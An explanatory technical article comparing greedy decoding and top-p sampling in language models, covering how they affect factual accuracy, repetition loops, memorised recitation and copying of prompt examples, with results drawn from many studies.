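# Greedy decoding and top-p sampling: copying, invention and factual reliability in generated text

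## How greedy decoding and top-p sampling choose the next word

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of writing how likely each possible next word is. It gives every candidate word a probability, and a separate rule, called the decoding strategy, uses those probabilities to choose one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable candidate, while top-p sampling draws at random from a short list of the most probable ones. The same model can therefore answer a question correctly under one rule and falsely under the other, or repeat a sentence from its instructions under one and produce a new sentence under the other. How much the choice of rule affects the truth of the text depends on the task and on how one decides that a sentence is true.

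### Tokens and the loop that produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A common word such as "the" is usually one token, and a rare name may take four or five. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens. At each step the model reads the context, meaning the prompt and whatever text it has generated so far, and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores (logits, in the field's jargon) can be any numbers at all. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. If $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, then

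$$P(v \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

The decoding strategy picks one token, the program adds it to the end of the context, and the model computes new probabilities for the next token from the longer text. This repeats until the strategy picks a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The loop never changes a token it has already added. Tanzania's capital is Dodoma, but if a model given the prompt "The capital of Tanzania is" produces the token "Dar", it will give nearly all its probability to "es" and then to "Salaam", and whatever it writes next will be about that city.

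### The strategies

Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest probability at every step. It involves no chance.

Temperature is a setting that reshapes the probabilities before a random draw. Each score is divided by a number $T$ before the softmax:

$$P_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}},$$

which comes to the same thing as raising every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that they add up to one. At $T = 1$ nothing changes. Below 1 the large probabilities grow at the expense of the small ones, and as $T$ approaches zero the most probable token takes everything, which is why "temperature zero" normally means greedy decoding. Above 1 the probabilities move closer together. No temperature above zero ever removes a token from the draw, however absurd the token may be. A draw at $T = 1$ from the full vocabulary goes by the name of pure or unrestricted sampling.

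Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and draws from those. Because $k$ is fixed, it can be too large for one context and too small for another. "The capital of France is" has one sensible continuation, so a list of forty lets in thirty-nine bad ones. In Aboulalaâ's other example, "The story begins with", a list of forty may exclude many good ones.

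Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, lets the length of the list vary. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, defined the list $V^{(p)}$ as the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$:

$$\sum_{v \in V^{(p)}} P(v \mid \text{context}) \ge p.$$

If $p'$ is the total that the set actually reaches, each token in it has the new probability

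$$P'(v) = \frac{P(v \mid \text{context})}{p'},$$

and every token outside has probability zero. Typical values of $p$ lie between 0.9 and 0.95. Where the model gives one token 97% of the probability, top-p at 0.95 has a list of one and behaves exactly like greedy decoding. Where the probability spreads thinly, the list may run to a thousand.

Beam search keeps several partial texts at once. With a beam of five, the program extends each of its five texts by every possible token, keeps the five most probable results, and repeats. At the end it returns the most probable text it has kept. Like greedy decoding, it involves no chance, but it can drop a text that starts with a probable token and has only improbable continuations.

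### Why Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p

The original argument for top-p concerned the quality of long passages. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with about 770 million parameters, the openings of web documents and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each strategy. They counted how many ended in a loop, meaning a phrase repeated at least three times. They also measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to the model. A perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

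| Text | Ending in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 texts | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Unrestricted sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% | 6.88 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 0.28% | 13.82 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |

Nearly three quarters of the greedy passages ended in loops. Unrestricted sampling instead produced text that was far less predictable than human writing and often made no sense. One continuation of a news item about stranded whales contained the word "umidauda", apparently a species of bird. Holtzman and colleagues blamed what they called the unreliable tail, the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability but together have a noticeable one. Aboulalaâ calculates that if the tail holds 3% of the probability at every step, a text of 500 tokens is practically certain to contain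 at least one token from it. By the same calculation, so will 46% of texts only 20 tokens long. Once such a token is in the context, the model has to continue from it. Top-p sampling cuts off the tail while keeping the variety that sampling provides.

This experiment provides very strong evidence against greedy decoding. The evidence that top-p beats a well-chosen top-k is weaker, because top-k with a list of 640 did about as well on both measures. Holtzman and colleagues were testing which strategy produces text that resembles human writing, and neither measure involves checking facts. Their top-p sample about the whales reads much better than the unrestricted one, but it drifts into a passage about birds and is not a reliable source of facts.

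### Three candidate answers

The comparison is different for the accuracy of short answers, as a small example shows. Suppose a question has three possible answers, each one token long, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. Suppose also that, over many questions with these probabilities, the top-ranked answer is right 60% of the time, the second 25% and the third 15%.

Greedy decoding always gives the top-ranked answer and is right 60% of the time. Unrestricted sampling gives each answer as often as its probability dictates, so its accuracy is

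$$0.60^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.445.$$

Top-p at 0.8 starts with the top answer, whose 0.60 falls short of 0.8, and adds the second, which brings the total to 0.85. There it stops, and the third answer drops out. Rescaling gives $0.60/0.85 \approx 0.706$ and $0.25/0.85 \approx 0.294$, and an accuracy of

$$0.706 \times 0.60 + 0.294 \times 0.25 \approx 0.497.$$

Spread over a hundred such questions, the right answers fall as follows.

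| Rank of the right answer | Questions | Right under greedy | Right under unrestricted sampling | Right under top-p at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 60 | 36 | 42.35 |
| Second | 25 | 0 | 6.25 | 7.35 |
| Third | 15 | 0 | 2.25 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 44.5 | 49.7 |

On average, unrestricted sampling gets 24 of the 60 questions that greedy decoding answers correctly wrong, and 8.5 of the other 40 right. Under these assumptions, no random rule can be more accurate than greedy decoding, because a random rule's accuracy is a weighted average of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, which cannot exceed 0.60.

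Changing the temperature can give results between these figures or outside their range. At $T = 0.5$ the three probabilities become 0.809, 0.140 and 0.051, and the accuracy of a draw rises to about 53%; at $T = 2$ it falls to 39%. Programs that combine the settings usually apply temperature before top-p, and the order can matter. At $T = 0.5$ the top answer's probability already exceeds 0.8, so top-p at 0.8 keeps only that answer, which is equivalent to greedy decoding. If top-p were applied first, the second answer would still appear about 15% of the time.

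Aboulalaâ defends sampling by arguing that a continuation which is correct in 45% of contexts ought to appear 45% of the time, and that greedy decoding over-represents it. This seems right for the opening of a story, because many continuations will do and someone reading a hundred stories wants variety. But when a question has a single right answer, reproducing the frequencies means sometimes giving a less likely answer, which in the example leads to fifteen fewer correct answers per hundred questions.

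### When the top-ranked answer is wrong

One of the forty questions on which greedy decoding fails might ask for the capital of Tanzania. In this invented example, the model gives a probability of 0.60 to Dar es Salaam, 0.25 to Dodoma, the correct answer, and 0.15 to Arusha. Greedy decoding always answers Dar es Salaam. Unrestricted sampling answers Dodoma 25% of the time, and top-p sampling at 0.8 does so 29.4% of the time because it excludes Arusha. If the correct answer had ranked third, top-p at 0.8 would have excluded it and, like greedy decoding, would always have answered incorrectly.

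In ten unrestricted draws, the right answer, Dodoma, has a 94% chance of appearing at least once. But nothing in the ten answers shows that it is the right one, and a majority vote would most likely still choose Dar es Salaam. The disagreement among the sampled answers is a sign of doubt, which greedy decoding can't provide because it gives the same answer all ten times.

Greedy decoding can also do worse than sampling across a whole class of questions. Suppose the probabilities are still 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, but the top-ranked answer is right only 30% of the time and the second 55%, as might happen with a popular misconception. Greedy decoding then scores 30%, unrestricted sampling 34% and top-p sampling at 0.8 about 37%. Greedy decoding does better than both whenever the top-ranked answer is also the one most often right.

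This is a weaker requirement than calibration. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that among all the cases in which it gives an event a probability of 0.60, the event happens 60% of the time. In symbols, where $\hat p$ is the stated probability,

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{event} \mid \hat p = q) = q \quad \text{for every } q \text{ between } 0 \text{ and } 1.$$

The model in the first version of the example is calibrated, while the one with the popular misconception is miscalibrated and ranks the answers wrongly. A model can also be miscalibrated but rank the answers correctly. If the three answers were right 45%, 30% and 25% of the time, the stated 0.60 would be overconfident, but greedy decoding would still be right more often than unrestricted sampling (45% against about 38%). Poor calibration alone makes the model's stated probabilities unreliable, but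 greedy decoding becomes the worse choice only when the ranking is wrong.

Training pushes a model towards calibration, because the standard training objective gives the best score to a model whose probabilities equal the true frequencies of tokens in text. Aboulalaâ's central distinction is between calibration about which token comes next and calibration about whether the resulting statement is true. The objective rewards only the first. Where most writers repeat a myth, a model with perfect token probabilities will give the myth a high probability. Aboulalaâ also reports a proof by Kalai and Vempala that a calibrated model of any design must produce falsehoods at some minimum rate, roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training text. Later training on human feedback tends to make the probabilities overconfident even as predictions of the next token.

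### The best token and the best sentence

The answers in the three-candidate example were one token long. In longer answers, choosing the most probable token at each step may not produce the most probable sentence. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the text so far is "The engineer behind the bridge was", and the next token is "a" with probability 0.6 or "Brunel" with probability 0.4. After "a", the next token is "local" (0.4), "young" (0.3) or "former" (0.3). After "Brunel", it is a full stop with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses "a" and then "local", a path with probability $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. The path through "Brunel" has probability $0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$. A beam search that keeps two partial texts would have found it. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (Wiher, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) states that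 greedy decoding is not guaranteed to find the most probable text, because each of its decisions is only locally the best.

A better search for probable text improves quality only up to a point. In machine translation the most probable output is often the empty string, according to research that Wiher and colleagues cite, and in open-ended writing quality rises with probability for a while and then falls. Wiher and colleagues compared strategies on five tasks and had human raters judge the quality of the results. Deterministic strategies such as beam search did better on tasks where the input largely fixes the output, such as translation, and worse on stories. The raters did not judge truth, so the experiment does not show which strategy is more accurate. The results are still a reason to distrust any general ranking of strategies based on a single task.

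### Greedy decoding on real servers

Greedy decoding involves no chance, but on real servers the same prompt sometimes gives different text. Computers round their numbers, so the result of a long sum depends very slightly on the order of addition. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), following an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that a server processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition, which shifts the scores slightly. When two tokens are nearly tied, that shift is enough to change which one is chosen. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by a hundredth of a percentage point in another.

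Such swaps are rare at any one step. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model running alone with the same model in a batch of 32 and found 62 swaps in 32,640 steps (0.19%), all where the top two scores were almost equal. The effect is larger over a long answer, because everything after a swap can differ. A short factual answer has few steps where a swap could occur, so the effect hardly changes the comparison between greedy decoding and sampling, but a single greedy run is still not a perfectly fixed reference point.

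Users of some recent commercial models cannot choose greedy decoding. *Claude Fable 5*, the model's page in the AWS documentation, requires temperature to be 1.0 and top-p to be at least 0.99, or both to be left unset. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. Controlled comparisons of decoding strategies therefore need models that let users change these settings, especially those that anyone can download and run.

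### True to the world, true to the source

So far "right" has meant agreement with the world, which is usually called factuality. Researchers generally check it against a reference such as Wikipedia. Many tasks instead call for faithfulness, which is agreement with a text that the user supplies, whether or not that text is true. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an article that says the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1931, when it opened in 1932. A summary that gives 1931 is faithful but false, so it passes a comparison with the article and fails a comparison with an encyclopedia. A summary that gives 1932 is factual but unfaithful, because that date isn't in the article, and its results are reversed. A decoding strategy that keeps the output close to the prompt can therefore improve the faithfulness score without improving the factuality score, and can even lower the factuality score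 when the prompt contains mistakes.

A model copies from context when it reproduces wording from its prompt or from the text it has already generated. It can therefore copy text that was not in its training data, such as a letter written this morning. A model recites training text when it produces wording that is absent from the context but was stored in its parameters during training. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard test for recitation, in which the tester gives the model the first part of a passage from the training text and checks whether greedy decoding reproduces the rest exactly.

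That test gives only a yes or a no. Cooper and colleagues instead calculated the probability that top-k sampling would produce the exact next fifty tokens. This probability is normally tiny. Even if the model gave each token a probability of 90%, it would produce all fifty only $0.9^{50}$ of the time, about once in two hundred attempts. They counted a passage as memorised if its probability reached one in a thousand, which takes an average of about 87% per token. Most of the models they tested had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that it reproduced nearly the whole book from its first few words, without any random draws.

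Text that a model recites from its training data is as reliable as the book or web page it came from, and text copied from the context is as reliable as the context. When the output matches a passage in the prompt, one can try to tell whether the model recited or copied it by removing the passage and running the model again. If the wording still appears, the model did not need the prompt to produce it. Every generated token joins the context, so the model can soon copy its own last sentence too.

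## Why greedy decoding repeats its own sentences

The loops that Holtzman and colleagues found in greedy text are very rare in human writing. In Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words, only about 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before. In *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), Xu, Liu and colleagues investigated how a model trained on such text ends up in loops.

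A 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikitext-103 was given the opening of a passage about a crater on the Moon. With greedy decoding, it first placed the crater near the south pole. It then wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" and repeated that sentence over and over. A crater can't easily be in both places, so at least one of the two statements is probably false. The repetition also affects any score that counts correct sentences.

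### The effect of an earlier copy

Xu and colleagues put a sentence into the context up to 100 times and recorded, at every token, the model's probability of repeating it again. For example, they could compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". Because they supplied the repetitions themselves, they could test sentences that the model would never write. They used three sets of 1,000 sequences: strings of random tokens, sentences from books, and sentences from Wikipedia articles outside the training data.

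Let $q_{n,l}$ be the probability of the $l$-th token of a sentence when the context already holds $n$ complete copies of that sentence, and let $L$ be the sentence's length in tokens. The average token probability is

$$\mathrm{TP}_n = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} q_{n,l}.$$

The rate of increase is the share of tokens that are more probable than they were with no earlier copy:

$$\mathrm{IP}_n = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\left[q_{n,l} > q_{0,l}\right].$$

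The winner rate, $\mathrm{WR}_n$, is the share of tokens that meet this condition and have the highest probability, so that greedy decoding would choose them. If the probability of "oranges" rises from 0.05 to 0.40 while "apples" is at 0.45, "oranges" counts towards the rate of increase but not towards the winner rate.

A single earlier copy made more than 90% of tokens more probable in all three sets, even the random strings. With further copies, all three measures rose until they levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect. It was stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with. The measures rose faster and higher for the book and Wikipedia sentences than for the random strings, and among the Wikipedia sentences they rose highest for the most probable fifth.

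This is good evidence that the copies themselves cause the rise, because Xu and colleagues controlled the number of copies. It comes from one fairly small model, but Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, found much the same curve in eleven instruction-tuned models with up to nine billion parameters. In most of them, the probability of repetition rose steeply over the first few copies and was still rising slowly after 200 copies.

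### From one copy to a loop

Greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token, so its sentences tend to have a high initial probability, and such sentences are the most prone to self-reinforcement. The next sentence may well open with the same word or two. This repeated opening raises the probability of the words that followed it the first time. If each of those words ranks first in turn, greedy decoding reproduces the whole sentence. The context then contains two copies, which raises the probabilities again and makes a third copy even more likely.

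To repeat a sentence exactly, greedy decoding must rank each of its tokens as the most probable next token. If this holds for 90% of tokens, a twenty-token sentence has two places, on average, where greedy decoding would choose a different token. But the margin can be tiny, since a probability of 0.40 against 0.39 for the next most likely token is enough.

Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why random sampling loops less. A sampled sentence usually has a lower initial probability than a greedy one, so the model is less likely to repeat it. Sampling can also pick a token that differs from the one in the earlier sentence. For example, if the model samples "named" instead of "located" after "The South Crater is", the text no longer matches the earlier copies.

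Chen and Wang worked out exactly when the second escape route is open. While the loop continues, the context is fixed, so the probability of completing another copy is the product of the probabilities the decoding strategy gives its tokens. Suppose a sentence has twelve tokens and the model gives each of them the same probability of repeating. The chance of one more complete copy is then as follows.

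| Model's probability for each token | Greedy decoding | Top-p at 0.9 | Unrestricted sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100% | under 1% | 0.2% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| 0.99 | 100% | 100% | 89% |

Once a token's probability reaches 0.9, top-p sampling at 0.9 can choose only that token, and Chen and Wang call such a position locked. Unrestricted sampling never locks, but if each repeated token has a probability of 0.99, it would still produce nearly eight more copies of the sentence on average before leaving the loop. Lowering the temperature before applying top-p reduces the probability needed for locking, to about 0.82 at a temperature of 0.7.

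In one set of measurements with top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the test passages, depending on the model, stayed locked in a loop after many repetitions. Top-p sampling therefore protects against loops mainly by making the first few copies unlikely, and helps little after that. This works well in ordinary prose. With the developers' recommended settings, Qwen3-4B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, never looped on prose prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B looped in 7% of cases. On prompts for tables, lists and computer data, where some repetition is legitimate, they looped in 21% and 16% of cases, respectively.

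Text can loop without locking. At a temperature of 0.6 with no top-p cut-off, locking was impossible, but 53 of Qwen's 360 structured texts still looped until they hit the length limit, compared with 59 at the recommended settings. At a temperature of 1, the number fell to 24. The low temperature seems to have contributed more to the looping than the cut-off did.

### Training a model to avoid loops

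If the probability of a sentence rises with each copy, one remedy is to train the model until it falls. Xu and colleagues' method, DITTO, takes a sentence from the training data, repeats it until it fills the model's context, and penalises the model unless each copy is less probable than the last. For a token with probability $P_n$ in the $n$-th repetition, the penalty is

$$-\log\left(1 - \left|P_n - \lambda P_{n-1}\right|\right),$$

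where training treats $P_{n-1}$ as fixed. The penalty is zero when $P_n = \lambda P_{n-1}$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the value they chose for open-ended text, a token with a probability of 0.8 in one copy should have 0.4 in the next and 0.2 in the one after. They alternated this training equally with ordinary training on real text, so that the model would keep the useful kind of repetition, such as a person's name recurring throughout an article.

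They then gave each model 50 words from unseen Wikipedia articles and had it generate the next 100 greedily. MAUVE, in the last column, measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing, on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlikelihood training, an older method, lowers the probability of words that have already appeared.

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Repeated sentences | MAUVE |
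|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.20% | 14.50% | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood, strongest version | 7.60% | 0.05% | 0.48 |
| DITTO | 22.00% | 2.85% | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1.10% | 0.01% | – |

DITTO halved the repeated sequences and removed four fifths of the repeated sentences. The unlikelihood method removed more repetition, but its continuations often had little to do with the prompt. Human raters chose DITTO's text over the standard model's in 84% of comparisons. Changing the decoding strategy reduced repetition even more. With top-p at 0.9, the standard model repeated only 1.40% of its four-word sequences and scored 0.94 on MAUVE without any extra training. DITTO raised the MAUVE score to 0.96.

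Neither the raters nor the measures assessed whether the text was true. One of DITTO's continuations, for an article about a 1920 dispute over bringing home the bodies of the dead, avoids the repetition loop but contradicts itself. It states that the public reaction to "the killings" was generally positive, then says that *The Times* called them appalling.

A similar remedy has since worked in industry. In *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, Wang, Zou and Min (2025) describe a system that explains financial software, in which repetition loops under greedy decoding stalled 75% to 80% of test runs. They trained the model on pairs of answers to prefer a clean answer to one that repeated a passage up to sixteen times, and processing times returned to normal.

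### Induction heads

Xu and colleagues measured the rise in probability but did not look inside the model for its cause, a gap they acknowledge. The leading candidate is the induction head, a type of attention head. An attention head is a small component that, at each token, draws information from earlier tokens in the context. A model has many attention heads arranged in layers, and later layers can use the output of earlier ones.

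*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with the sequence ABCAB, which the model should continue with C. This takes two attention heads. The first, in an earlier layer, attaches to each token a record of the token before it, so the C is marked as preceded by B. At the final B, the second head, called the induction head, attends to the token marked as preceded by B, which is the C, and raises the score of C as the next token.

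*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads as attention heads that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attend to the token that came next last time and increase its score. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", they make "sat on the mat" a more likely continuation. The rule works for any tokens, which would explain why Xu and colleagues saw the probability rise even for random strings. It also applies to text the user supplies, such as an example in the prompt.

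The evidence is stronger for small models than for large ones. When Olsson and colleagues disabled induction heads in small models made only of attention layers, the models lost most of their ability to use earlier context. For large models they had mainly correlations, such as induction heads appearing suddenly in training at the same point that the models got sharply better at using context. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the mechanism in larger models is also more complicated than a pair of heads.

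### More than one way into a loop

Induction heads need something to copy, so they explain how a loop continues better than how it starts. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared loops that arise by themselves with loops that the prompt sets up. They gave the first 50 characters of 16,000 human sentences to Pythia, a family of research models. With greedy decoding, the 1.4-billion-parameter version looped on 82% of them. They then gave the model two copies of each repeated passage without the text that had originally preceded it, and the model continued the same loop.

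The outputs were identical, but their probabilities differed. The model gave the looping passage a high probability from the first round after the natural text, whereas after the bare copies the probability started low and rose sharply around the second round. Two attention heads contributed to both kinds of loop, and others contributed strongly to only one. Under top-p sampling with several copies in the prompt, the bare copies kept producing much the same loop even at high values of $p$, while the natural prompts led to more varied text.

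The difference in initial confidence is the weakest part of this evidence. Mahaut and Franzon kept only natural prompts that led to loops and cut each one off where the loop began, so their selection partly explains the high probability at that point. The contrast between the heads is more convincing, although it nearly disappeared in the smallest Pythia model. A reasonable reading is that loops can start for various reasons, and the same copying heads contribute once the context contains two copies.

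In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) argue that one reason is errors in learning. They studied reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. On problems from an American mathematics competition, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its greedy responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose workings it had learned to imitate, looped in 4%. With perfect learning, the small model would loop no more often than QwQ-32B, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to these errors.

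They reproduced such an error with a puzzle in which a model must navigate a diagram. Five paths lead away from a junction. In the training examples, the walker at the junction takes the correct path 70% of the time and goes back to the start 30% of the time. A model that cannot tell the five paths apart spreads the 70% over all of them, which gives 14% to each and leaves "go back" as the most probable step. Greedy decoding then goes back every time. The model ranks the options wrongly, as with Dar es Salaam in the capital-city example, and this error can occur without self-reinforcement. The models they trained behaved much like this. Greedy decoding reached the goal in only 5% of cases, while choosing a path at random would have succeeded in 20%.

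Pipis and colleagues produced self-reinforcement by making one in every thousand training examples an endless loop. The probability of going back then rose towards 1 as a loop continued, whereas without those examples it stayed roughly level. Raising the temperature shortened the loops but didn't correct the ranking. In a version of the puzzle that allowed wrong turns, the model took 67 steps on average at a temperature of 1, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. Pipis and colleagues therefore regard the high temperatures that most providers recommend for reasoning models as a stopgap.

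### Training data or copying circuits

Researchers disagree about where repetition comes from. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, trace it to the training data. Good writing often repeats words and phrases because the grammar or subject requires it, and they argue that models learn this pattern and exaggerate it. They sorted each of five datasets by how repetitive the texts were, divided it into six equal parts, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive parts produced more repetitive text under greedy decoding.

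Repetitive texts may differ from others in many ways, so the sorting shows only a correlation. Li and colleagues got stronger evidence from a second experiment, in which they randomly hid repeated phrases from the model's attention while training it on Wikitext-103, so that it could not rely on them to predict later words. The share of repeated four-word sequences in its output fell from 32.64% to 2.14%. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen words reduced it only to 22.66%. Hiding repeated phrases also made the model worse at predicting real text, with perplexity rising from 21.98 to 28.26, which suggests that copying from context helps prediction. In the same test, DITTO reduced the share of repeated sequences only to 28.34%, far less than the halving that Xu and colleagues reported. The two teams used different models and prompt lengths, and the size of DITTO's benefit clearly depends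 on the set-up.

The rival explanation is that repetition comes from the trained network, and above all from its copying circuits. The two explanations overlap. Li and colleagues left the words of the training text unchanged but hid earlier phrases from attention, and a copying circuit would need access to those phrases in order to form. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) tested the link between repetition in the data and copying circuits by varying the share of stretches of training text that contained a repeated pair of words. Induction heads became stronger as that share rose. They did not form at the lowest share, or when the model saw 16 or fewer tokens at a time. On this evidence, repetition in the data leads to copying circuits, which lead to repetition in the output.

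Data may still not be the whole cause. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) compared 17 existing models. She gave each model two random tokens, took its top-ranked next token, then showed it only the latest two tokens and repeated the process. Some models ended up repeating a single token forever. Pythia with 160 million parameters did so from 43% of the starting pairs, and GPT-Neo with 125 million did so from 5%. Both had learned from the same collection of text, so something other than the data and model size must account for the difference. But a model that is shown only two tokens can't see an earlier sentence, so the procedure provides little evidence about the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured. Vera Zúñiga also points out that comparing finished models cannot refute an experiment that changed the training.

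### What it costs to suppress copying

Much of the copying that sustains loops is useful elsewhere. Chen and Wang tested DRY, a popular setting that lowers the score of any token that would extend a match with earlier text. It reduced loops but also lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because a derivation has to reuse its own expressions. When the user asked for a text word for word, the success rate dropped from over 90% to about 10%.

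Disabling the components inside the model has a similar drawback. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, studied Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 attention heads and about 459,000 neurons, the much smaller units that lie between the attention layers. To identify the repetition neurons, they compared each neuron's activity in the 30 tokens before a repetition began with its activity in the 30 tokens after, and selected those whose activity rose most.

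They then tested how well the model could learn from examples in its prompt. The prompt showed ten labelled items, such as "XHXH" with one label and "ZEWF" with another, and the model had to label an eleventh. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of patterned items the model labelled correctly, across five such tasks.

| Disabled components | Change on patterned items |
|---|---|
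| 250 repetition neurons, middle layers | −2 to −7 |
| 250 repetition neurons, last layers | −38 to −68 |
| 31 induction heads | −53 to −77 |

Disabling the induction heads and the last-layer neurons together lowered accuracy on items with a pattern by over 90 points in three of the five tasks. These figures somewhat overstate the damage, because the model also became better at recognising items without a pattern. On the "XHXH" task, disabling the induction heads lowered accuracy by 77 points on items with a pattern and raised it by 15 on items without one, so overall accuracy fell by about 31 points.

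Disabling neurons in the middle layers can reduce repetition with less harm to translation than disabling those in the last layer. Doan and colleagues took 100 greedy texts that had looped and disabled components at the point where the repetition began. Disabling the last-layer neurons cut repetition by up to 40%, and disabling those in the middle layers also reduced it. In translation from Czech, German and Chinese into English, disabling the middle-layer neurons lowered BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation, by less than one point, while disabling the last-layer neurons lowered it by between 4 and 12 points. Induction heads were harder to use for reducing repetition. Disabling randomly chosen heads also reduced it to some extent, and disabling more than the top 3% of induction heads brought some of it back.

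## Asked for a new example, the model copies the one it was shown

A language model can copy a sentence from its prompt as easily as it can repeat one it wrote itself. Many prompts give a worked example and then ask for something similar but new. If the model reuses the example, its reply has the right form but answers a different question.

### GPT-2 as a crowd worker

In *The Turking Test*, Efrat and Levy (2020) gave the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 instructions that researchers had written for crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. The model had to write new items for three datasets. For SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, it read a photo caption and had to write one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For SQuAD, it had to write questions whose answers were phrases in a given Wikipedia paragraph.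 For NewsQA, it had to write questions about the highlights of a news story. Only the instructions for SNLI and NewsQA included worked examples.

The marking was lenient. An answer counted even if irrelevant text followed it, the three SNLI sentences could come in any order, and the SQuAD questions needed no answers. Greedy decoding still scored 0% on all three tasks in preliminary runs, so Efrat and Levy generated 500 outputs per task for the main test using top-p sampling at 0.9. Two outputs were valid for SNLI (0.4%), one for SQuAD (0.2%) and 21 for NewsQA (4.2%).

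This is weak evidence that top-p is better. If greedy decoding also succeeded 0.4% of the time, a hundred greedy outputs would contain no valid SNLI answer about two-thirds of the time. The gap on NewsQA may be real, but Efrat and Levy do not say how many greedy outputs they tried.

In a sample of 150 outputs per task, the model had worked from the example in the instructions in 11% of the SNLI outputs and 6% of the NewsQA outputs, and all of these outputs were wrong. The SNLI example had a caption about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as a true sentence and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as one that might be true. Given a caption about a woman in sunglasses holding a pink phone, GPT-2 copied that caption, which is true of the photo, and then both sentences about animals, which were about a different photo.

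Sometimes the model copied only the example's subject. The NewsQA example was about the American politicians Sarah Palin and John McCain. Given highlights about an auction that included a jacket and a rhinestone-studded glove, GPT-2 generated the question, "Does this item fit with Palin's personality?" A search for copied sentences would miss this question because it is new.

All of these copies came from top-p sampling, so random choice does not prevent copying. The model likely gave the copied words high probabilities, because sampling would otherwise rarely reproduce a whole sentence.

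Efrat and Levy report greedy decoding results only for simpler tasks, in which GPT-2 had to list the nouns in a sentence or pick out a particular word or letter.

| Task | Correct with greedy decoding | Greedy outputs that repeated the sentence or instructions |
|---|---|---|
| List all nouns | 9.0% | 10% |
| List the nouns that meet a condition | 3.5% | 30% |
| Write the nth word | 2.0% | 46% |
| Write the nth letter | 1.3% | 59% |

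Always answering "the" would have scored 6.4% on the word task, and always answering "e" 13.8% on the letter task. Top-p sampling did worse than greedy decoding on all four tasks and scored 0% on both noun tasks. This fits the idea that greedy decoding suits questions with one right answer, although both methods scored very poorly. Efrat and Levy measured copying with top-p on one set of tasks and with greedy decoding on another, so their figures do not show which method copies more.

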